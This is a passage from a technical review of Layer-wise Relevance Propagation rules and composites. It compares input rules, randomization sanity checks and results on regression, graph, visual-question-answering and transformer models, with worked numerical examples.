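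- Canonization changed the best γ in the lowest convolutions for region perturbation, so a value tuned on the original network may not suit the canonized one.

This supports the main idea behind composites, and it supports dividing the convolutions by depth, as the 2019 overview chapter does. Rao and colleagues could not have found this in their gamma tests, because they used the same γ in every convolution.

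However, the search found a different best combination for each of region perturbation, localization and sparseness, and these combinations produced visibly different heatmaps. Anyone tuning a composite therefore has to decide first which property matters most.

The search also included six uniform settings for each version of the network, one for each γ, but Pahde and colleagues do not report their scores separately, so the averages can't show whether the best composite beat the best uniform gamma rule. The averages also hide interactions, such as a γ in the dense layers that works well only with a particular γ in the layers below. The finding that the head does not affect stability may not apply to other data, since the epsilon rule in the head made heatmaps much less stable on VOC.

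### What the input rule does to noise and detail

The input rule decides how relevance reaches individual pixels, so it has a direct effect on speckle. Suppose a first-layer neuron compares two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 on the left one and −1 on the right one. The pixels have values of 1.5 and 1, within a range from −2 to 2, so the neuron's output is 0.5. If its relevance is 1, the rules divide it as follows:

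| Input rule | Left pixel | Right pixel | Total absolute relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 | 3.29 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| box | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1 |
| flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Many neurons in the first layer make comparisons like this one. The z, gamma and alpha-beta rules then give neighbouring pixels large values of opposite sign, which look like speckle. The box and flat rules can't produce these opposite signs because none of their shares are negative.

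However, both rules lose detail. The right pixel lowers the neuron's output, but the box rule gives it positive relevance because a brighter pixel would have lowered the output further. The flat rule also doesn't distinguish between the two pixels.

In a first layer like VGG-16's, where the filters cover 3 × 3 pixels and move one pixel at a time, the flat rule acts as an ordinary 3 × 3 blur away from the edges. Each pixel there receives the average of the relevance at the nine nearest positions in the first layer, summed over the channels. If the noise at the nine positions were independent, the blur would reduce its standard deviation to a third. The blur also spreads a single relevant point over nine pixels and merges lines that are only a pixel or two apart.

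The blur is wider on a ResNet. Zennit's tutorial applies EpsilonPlusFlat to ResNet-18, whose first filters cover 7 × 7 pixels and move two pixels at a time. Along each axis, a pixel falls under three or four filter positions, depending on whether its coordinate is even or odd, so some pixels receive relevance from 16 positions and others from only 9. The heatmap has a faint grid even if relevance is the same everywhere in the first layer. Pahde and colleagues saw a checkerboard in their ResNet-50 heatmaps without the flat rule, and they attribute it to the shortcuts that shrink the picture between stages.

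The box rule is the only input rule their study measured directly. They applied uniform z-plus, with and without the box rule at the input, to a network that answers questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. With canonization, the box rule raised mass accuracy from 0.70 to 0.83 on simple questions and from 0.77 to 0.86 on complex ones. Average sensitivity hardly changed, going from 1.39 to 1.35 on simple questions and from 1.35 to 1.34 on complex ones. The box rule therefore improved localization without making the heatmaps noticeably more stable. But z-plus, like the box rule, has no negative shares, so this comparison doesn't show how much noise the box rule removes when it replaces the z or gamma rule.

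How the three colour values were combined mattered more than the input rule. In the results above, Pahde and colleagues dropped negative relevances, squared the rest and summed them for each pixel. Squaring increases the share of the strongest pixels. When they used the largest absolute value instead, mass accuracy for the box version on simple questions fell from 0.83 to 0.46, still above the 0.38 for plain z-plus. Mass accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if they combine the colours in the same way.

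Evidence on the flat rule is thinner. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested only how it affects localization, not whether it makes heatmaps more stable.

### The dispute over randomization tests

The random-weight test that Sixt and colleagues applied to LRP comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). Adebayo's team randomized networks one layer at a time from the top down and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

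The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that failing methods are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" did not test LRP by name, but it tested gradient times input, which equals the uniform z rule in a ReLU network. When the sign was ignored, the heatmaps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. When the sign was kept, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

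Sixt and colleagues found that uniform alpha-beta rules fail the test. They also confirmed a bug in the code used by Adebayo and colleagues. The bug had made guided backpropagation look even less sensitive than it is. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z-plus heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues compared both the heatmap and its inverse with the original and kept the higher similarity. This prevented a change of sign alone from counting as a pass.

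Binder and five co-authors, most of them developers of LRP, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. They found that it contradicts occlusion tests. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they replaced the 30 patches of each photograph that a method rated most relevant with blurred copies. The predicted probability fell faster for guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although the first group did worse on the randomization test.

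This comparison is weaker evidence for LRP than it may seem, because guided backpropagation did well, as in the patch test by Gu and colleagues, even though it largely ignores the upper layers.

Binder's mathematical argument is stronger. The structural similarity index, which researchers often use to compare the heatmaps, depends on their covariance. If two heatmaps $A$ and $B$ have equal means, and leaving aside small constants, it is

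$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

Independent noise raises the variances in the denominator but not the covariance. Suppose a method produces a pattern with variance 1 that does not depend on the weights, plus noise with variance 3 that differs each time. The covariance is 1 and each variance is 4, so the similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. The method appears to pass, although only the noise changed. Binder shows that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness. Tuning γ with this test might therefore produce a noisier explanation.

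The other objection is that a good heatmap should keep some features when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no set of upper weights can make the output depend on it. Binder and colleagues illustrate this on VGG-16. Their composite uses the box rule at the input, the γ rule in the convolutions, with γ falling from 1 in the lowest to 0.01 in the highest, and the z rule in the dense layers. After they randomized everything above layer 12, a lake's surface remained irrelevant and the outline of a fish was still visible.

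Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Consider two equally large groups of inputs to a neuron, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder's theorem implies that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most a 3.2% chance of matching or exceeding it. If the weak group has nine times as many inputs, the limit rises to 9.3%. The effect is even stronger in a ResNet, because its shortcuts bypass the randomized weights. When the researchers randomized one of the last convolutions in ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that hardly changed was correct.

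Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They averaged each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the photograph to reduce the noise, and they randomized from the bottom up so that no trained layers remained beneath the random ones. Gradient methods then did worse, as Binder's argument predicts, while z-plus and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the ranking, but most of the gap remained. Some noise may be left after averaging 50 copies, although using more copies changed the scores little.

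Hedström and colleagues also propose a version that avoids comparing two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the relevance values into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much it rises when all the weights are random:

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}.$$

A positive score means the relevance values became more disordered. Noise can no longer lower a similarity score, but the histogram does not show where in the image the values are. If randomization moved all the relevance from a dog to the sky without changing the values, the score would be zero.

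Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when a change to the weights alters the network's behaviour. They recommend using the test only to check for an effect, not to rank methods that show one. A composite that passes with a similarity of 0.6 is therefore not necessarily worse than one that passes with 0.4.

The same caution applies to the random-logit scores, because noise can also make the heatmaps for two classes less similar. Noise may partly explain the low scores of EpsilonAlpha2Beta1, which is the least stable of the three on every canonized ImageNet network in the table. Noise is a much less likely explanation for EpsilonPlus on VGG-16, where the random-logit score fell from 1.00 to 0.54 although the heatmaps were almost as stable as those from uniform z-plus.

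## Uniform rules in regression, graph, question-answering and transformer models

Outside photo classification, a uniform rule often performs as well as a composite or better. This is sometimes because the network is shallow, sometimes because its inputs can be negative, and sometimes because the benchmark doesn't measure what a composite improves. The composite's clearest advantage is on a task in which part of each image counts against the prediction.

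### Evidence for and against in one image

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a task whose definition determines the correct heatmap. Each 65 × 65 pixel image contains circles and squares, and pixels have the value 1 inside a shape and 0 elsewhere. A convolutional network decides which kind of shape covers more area. For the answer "squares", the correct heatmap assigns +1 to each square pixel, −1 to each circle pixel and 0 to the background. The researchers study climate data, but this benchmark is a plain classification task.

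The network has three convolutional and three dense layers. It was trained on 450,000 images and classified over 99% of the test images correctly, so it should compute nearly the intended function. The table shows how well the heatmaps correlated with the correct heatmap on example images.

| Rules | Zennit preset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| z in the dense layers, z-plus in the convolutions | EpsilonPlus | 0.8–0.9 |
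| The same with flat at the input | EpsilonPlusFlat | about 0.7 |
| Uniform z | none | 0.5–0.6 |
| Uniform z-plus | ExcitationBackprop | 0.1–0.2 |

Uniform z-plus found the shapes but gave them all the same sign. In one example, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle covers 180. A heatmap that marked those 450 pixels +1 and all others 0 would have a correlation of 0.19 with the correct heatmap. In another example, with areas of 342 and 255 pixels, the correlation would be 0.14. Wrong signs alone could therefore explain the z-plus score. Uniform z mostly had the right signs but was noisy. A correct heatmap would also score 0.55 if it had added independent noise with about 2.3 times the heatmap's variance.

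When Mamalakis and colleagues explained the rejected class, which had a negative logit, z-plus marked every shape as negative because it gives every pixel the output's sign. The composite's dense layers can give each area its own sign, which is enough here because the shapes never overlap.

Depth also matters. A second network, with eight convolutions and two dense layers, counts atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) in climate simulations. Heatmaps from the uniform z rule were too noisy to read, while those from the composite highlighted wind patterns near expert-marked rivers. This is weaker evidence than the result on the shapes, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for this task and the network was right only 62% of the time.

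The composite failed a different test, in which the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the network's outputs the same. This made the pixels inside a shape 0. Uniform z, uniform z-plus and the composite all gave those pixels no relevance and highlighted only the outlines. The flat version's results didn't change, because the flat rule doesn't depend on pixel values.

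For example, if a neuron has one input of 1, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, its output is 2 and the input gets all the relevance. If the input is shifted down to 0 and the bias raised to 2 to compensate, the output is still 2, but the z rule gives the input no relevance. The box rule would still give it all the relevance if its bounds also moved down by 1, though the study didn't test that rule. For data in which zero is a meaningful value, such as temperatures in Celsius, the choice of input rule may therefore matter more than the choice between a composite and a uniform rule.

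### Regression

Losing the sign of a contribution does more harm in regression, where inputs can raise or lower the predicted quantity. Suppose two inputs contribute +4 and −5 to a temperature forecast of 1 degree below average. The z rule assigns them +4 and −5. The z-plus rule assigns −1 to the first input, which raised the forecast, and 0 to the second, which lowered it. People explaining a classifier rarely see this error because they usually choose the winning class, whose logit is usually positive.

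*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1 in every layer. Its network forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-equation model of simplified convection. The network has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons and predicts the system's three variables a short time ahead from their current values. All its layers are dense, so Zennit's EpsilonPlus would also use the epsilon rule throughout, but with a much smaller ε.

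The relevances had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, as the near-equivalence of the two methods predicts. Switching only the penultimate layer to gamma left the correlation at 0.95, but switching it to z-plus lowered the correlation to 0.68, or from 0.90 to 0.50 when signs were ignored. A single positive-only layer therefore changed the explanation substantially, even in a network this small. The study suggests that positive-only rules may still suit a narrower question, such as which inputs drove a heatwave.

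The researchers also compared the methods with references they calculated from the Lorenz equations, without the network. For gradient times input and LRP, the reference is each variable's value times the true derivative of the forecast. Except for the z-plus variant, the magnitudes of the attributions correlated with those of their own references at 0.86 to 0.99. But the reference for LRP has the same form as gradient times input, so it favours the epsilon rule. The agreement suggests that the network learned the right derivatives, but it is not independent evidence that epsilon is the best rule for regression.

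The outputs are standardized, so in the last layer an ε of 0.1 also halves the relevance of a forecast one tenth of a standard deviation from the mean, ignoring biases. A smaller ε would bring the sum of the relevances closer to the forecast.

### Graph networks

A graph network works on nodes joined by links, such as proteins that interact. In each layer, a node combines its own value with the sum of its neighbours' values. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, compared four rules on small artificial graphs in which they knew which nodes carried the signal. They planted four patterns:

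- **Hub:** a central node and its direct neighbours, among 10 nodes.
- **Pathway:** five connected nodes among 12.
- **Cascade:** a chain of five nodes among 12, with a signal that grows along the chain.
- **Needle:** a single node among eight.

The signal was positive in one class and negative in the other. The network had three graph layers, averaged the results over all nodes and ended in one linear layer. For each pattern, the researchers applied all four rules to the same trained network. Each cell gives the share of absolute relevance on the signal nodes, then the share of graphs in which the top-ranked node was a signal node.

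| Pattern | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.60 | 0.59, 0.64 |
| Pathway | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.91, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.60 |
| Cascade | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.88, 1.00 | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.56, 0.60 |
| Needle | 0.16, 0.27 | 0.22, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.33 | 0.23, 0.27 |

Spreading relevance equally across all nodes would put 0.42 of it on the signal nodes for the pathway and cascade, and 0.125 for the needle. Gamma and epsilon are clearly ahead on the first three patterns.

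Negative inputs probably explain why z-plus did badly. Higgins and colleagues used a version of the rule that keeps only positive inputs and positive weights, so a node with a negative value receives no relevance. In one of the two classes, the signal nodes have negative values. A rule that always succeeded on the positive class and always failed on the negative one would rank a signal node first in half the graphs, not far below the roughly 60% that z-plus achieved.

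This z-plus rule matches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 only if activations are never negative. For example, an input of −2 with a weight of −3 contributes +6, which the alpha-beta rule counts as positive but z-plus drops.

Alpha-beta seems to have had a different problem, finding the right nodes but often giving them the wrong sign. On the hub, it put 84% of the absolute relevance on the signal nodes but only 59% of the positive relevance. Higgins and colleagues don't state their α, β or γ, so other settings might have done better.

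The needle results reflect the network more than the rules. The network was right on only 80% of the needle graphs but on all of the graphs with other patterns. In the paper's separate comparison of LRP with other methods, which used a network with perfect accuracy on the needle task, the result was much better, with the epsilon rule putting 65% of the relevance on the right node.

Epsilon and gamma also scored similarly in that comparison. Gamma's largest lead on the first three patterns is about 0.02, while epsilon's score on the pathway changed from 0.72 to 0.89 between the two runs. Higgins and colleagues then used epsilon throughout their analysis of breast-cancer data.

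They didn't test a composite. It would have differed from a uniform rule only in the single layer above the graph layers. The network is also too shallow for much noise to build up, so the usual reason for avoiding epsilon in the lower layers doesn't apply.

### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a network answers a question about a picture. Arras, Osman and Samek (*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, 2020) used computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", they assumed the relevance should fall on that sphere and had an exact mask of its pixels. Their benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones.

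The network processes the picture with four convolutions. It combines pairs of positions from the resulting grid with the question, passes each pair through four dense layers and adds up the results. Three more dense layers then map the sum to one of 28 answers. This structure allowed the researchers to try two composites, one with epsilon in the last three layers and one with epsilon in all seven dense layers.

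| Rules | Result on simple questions |
|---|---|
| Box at the input, z-plus everywhere else | best, mass accuracy 0.85 |
| Box at the input, epsilon in the last three layers, z-plus between | equal or slightly worse |
| Z-plus everywhere | mass accuracy 0.80 |
| Epsilon in all dense layers, z-plus in the convolutions | consistently worse than the best |
| Epsilon everywhere | very poor |

The best-performing configuration does not use epsilon in the head, though it is not strictly uniform because the input layer has its own rule. On questions about colour, the composite with epsilon in the last three layers did equally well. The fourth row shows what Zennit's EpsilonPlus would do, since it matches layers by type and so treats the four middle dense layers the same as the final three. A preset that treats every dense layer as part of the head can therefore be worse than either a uniform rule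 or a composite fitted to the network by hand.

Arras and colleagues selected each method's best variant on the benchmark itself, so the scores may somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 after the same tuning.

Z-plus worked here without an epsilon head because the question enters in the middle of the network and changes the activations above the convolutions. A different question therefore produces a different heatmap, even with z-plus alone. In a photo classifier, by contrast, the convolutions process the image in the same way whichever class the user wants to explain. Over 90% of the relevance fell on objects, and most of that fell on the correct one.

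The heatmaps hardly depend on the answer, though, so the one for "metal" is nearly the same as the one for "rubber". Pahde and colleagues ran the random-logit test on this kind of network and got scores of 0.99 or 1.00 for z-plus after canonization, with or without the box rule. The benchmark can't detect this because its mask depends on the question, not the answer. It therefore doesn't measure a composite's main advantage, which is its sensitivity to the chosen output.

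The poor result for uniform epsilon may also partly reflect how the images were scaled. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the grey background was well above zero and could receive relevance. Gradient times input, which is nearly the same method as uniform epsilon, reached a mass accuracy of only 0.43, and Arras and colleagues expect that centring the data would have raised it. Integrated gradients scored 0.27 with a black starting image and 0.71 with the average colour, which shows how much the choice of reference can matter.

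The two teams' results on canonization can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Arras and colleagues found that merging batch normalization didn't help, but they chose their settings on simple questions. Pahde and colleagues found that canonization left the rank accuracy of the best rules at 0.70 on simple questions and raised it from 0.54 to 0.63 on complex ones.

### Why layer types say little about a transformer

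Transformers process text or image patches as a sequence of tokens and use attention to pass information between them. Most of a transformer's weights are in dense layers. Some of these layers prepare the attention step, some transform one token at a time, and one produces the output. A preset that assigns rules by layer type gives them all the same rule despite their different functions.

Much of the computation also happens outside any layer with weights. In attention, the network multiplies attention weights by the tokens' values and adds up the products. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 5 and −5. The result is 4 − 1 = 3, so the second token lowered it. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$, $V_{ip}$ is the value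 and $O_{jp}$ the result, the attention weight receives

$$R_{ji} = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}.$$

With a relevance of 3 and a negligible ε, the two attention weights receive 2 and −0.5 and the two values receive the same amounts, so the total is still 3.

Under Zennit's presets, the ordinary derivative multiplies the relevance of 3 by each attention weight and assigns 2.4 and 0.6 to the two tokens' values, so the second token now appears to have raised the result. The attention weights receive 15 and −15, so the relevances also no longer add up to 3. Changing the rule for the dense layers cannot fix this.

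Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, propose assigning rules to basic operations, such as additions and matrix products, instead of layers. New kinds of layer keep appearing, but they mostly recombine the same operations. The paper's toolkit, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations. These rules covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 models, including language, speech and image networks. LXT, the toolkit that implements AttnLRP, needs a modified copy of each model it supports.

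To divide relevance between the two inputs of an addition, DynamicLRP needs their values, but PyTorch doesn't store them because the derivative of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP therefore leaves a placeholder and continues down the network until it finds a stored value. It then recalculates the missing inputs and completes the postponed step.

Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting the relevance at an addition in proportion to the absolute value of each input. If a shortcut contributes +3 and a block −1, a relevance of 2 is split into 1.5 and 0.5. Splitting it in proportion to the signed values would give 3 and −1. Two toolkits that use the same rules in every dense layer can therefore still differ in which parts of a transformer they show as opposing the output, if they split relevance differently at additions.

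### Epsilon for text, gamma for images

AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in the dense layers of language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers, where noise is a bigger problem. Arras and colleagues note that using the epsilon rule in every layer had worked well on text and other sequences, but it did badly on the images they tested.

A likely reason is that users of a language model want one score per token (a word or word fragment). They get it by summing the relevance of all the numbers that represent the token, 1,024 in RoBERTa-large. If the noise is independent across those numbers, summing increases it only 32-fold, while a consistent signal increases 1,024-fold. This relative reduction in noise doesn't occur in heatmaps that score each pixel separately.

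Lee and Millan Arias tested RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, two language models that find the answer to a question in a passage. They used the gamma rule with γ = 0.001, which multiplies positive contributions by 1.001 and so is close to the z rule in practice. The most relevant token was inside the model's predicted answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large.

These numbers are high, but the test is easy to pass. A model that scores each token as a possible start of the answer depends heavily on the token at that position, so many rules would assign relevance to that token. The test also doesn't measure whether a rule marks the words in the passage that identify the answer. Lee and Millan Arias didn't test another rule this way, so the results show that the software works on these models, but not how epsilon compares with other rules.

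Their test on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 is more informative. They removed image patches from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, integrated gradients 0.10, gradient times input about 0 and a random order −0.02.

DynamicLRP used γ = 0.001 in the dense layers here as well, and γ = 130 in the single convolution applied to the patches. Its dense layers therefore nearly followed the z rule, yet it did far better than gradient times input. Most of the difference must come from how it handles the other steps, such as attention and normalization. The large γ in the convolution probably matters less, since it can only move relevance within a patch.

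On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and a Zennit version of LRP scored 1.69. The test removed single pixels and, unlike the 2026 game-theoretic study, included a random order. Removing the most relevant pixels first lowered the curve by 2.72 with Zennit and 2.65 with DynamicLRP, while removing pixels in random order lowered it by 2.40. So most of the drop came from scattering altered pixels over the image, regardless of which pixels they were. Measuring the area between two curves cancels most of this effect.

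The game-theoretic study's pixel-flipping results on ViT-B/16 support the advice to use gamma on vision transformers, but which value of γ to use remains unclear. A suitable value for SwinV2-T was about 1,000, a million times the value Lee and Millan Arias used in their dense layers. The networks, the treatment of attention and the tests all differ, so these results don't establish a default γ for new models.
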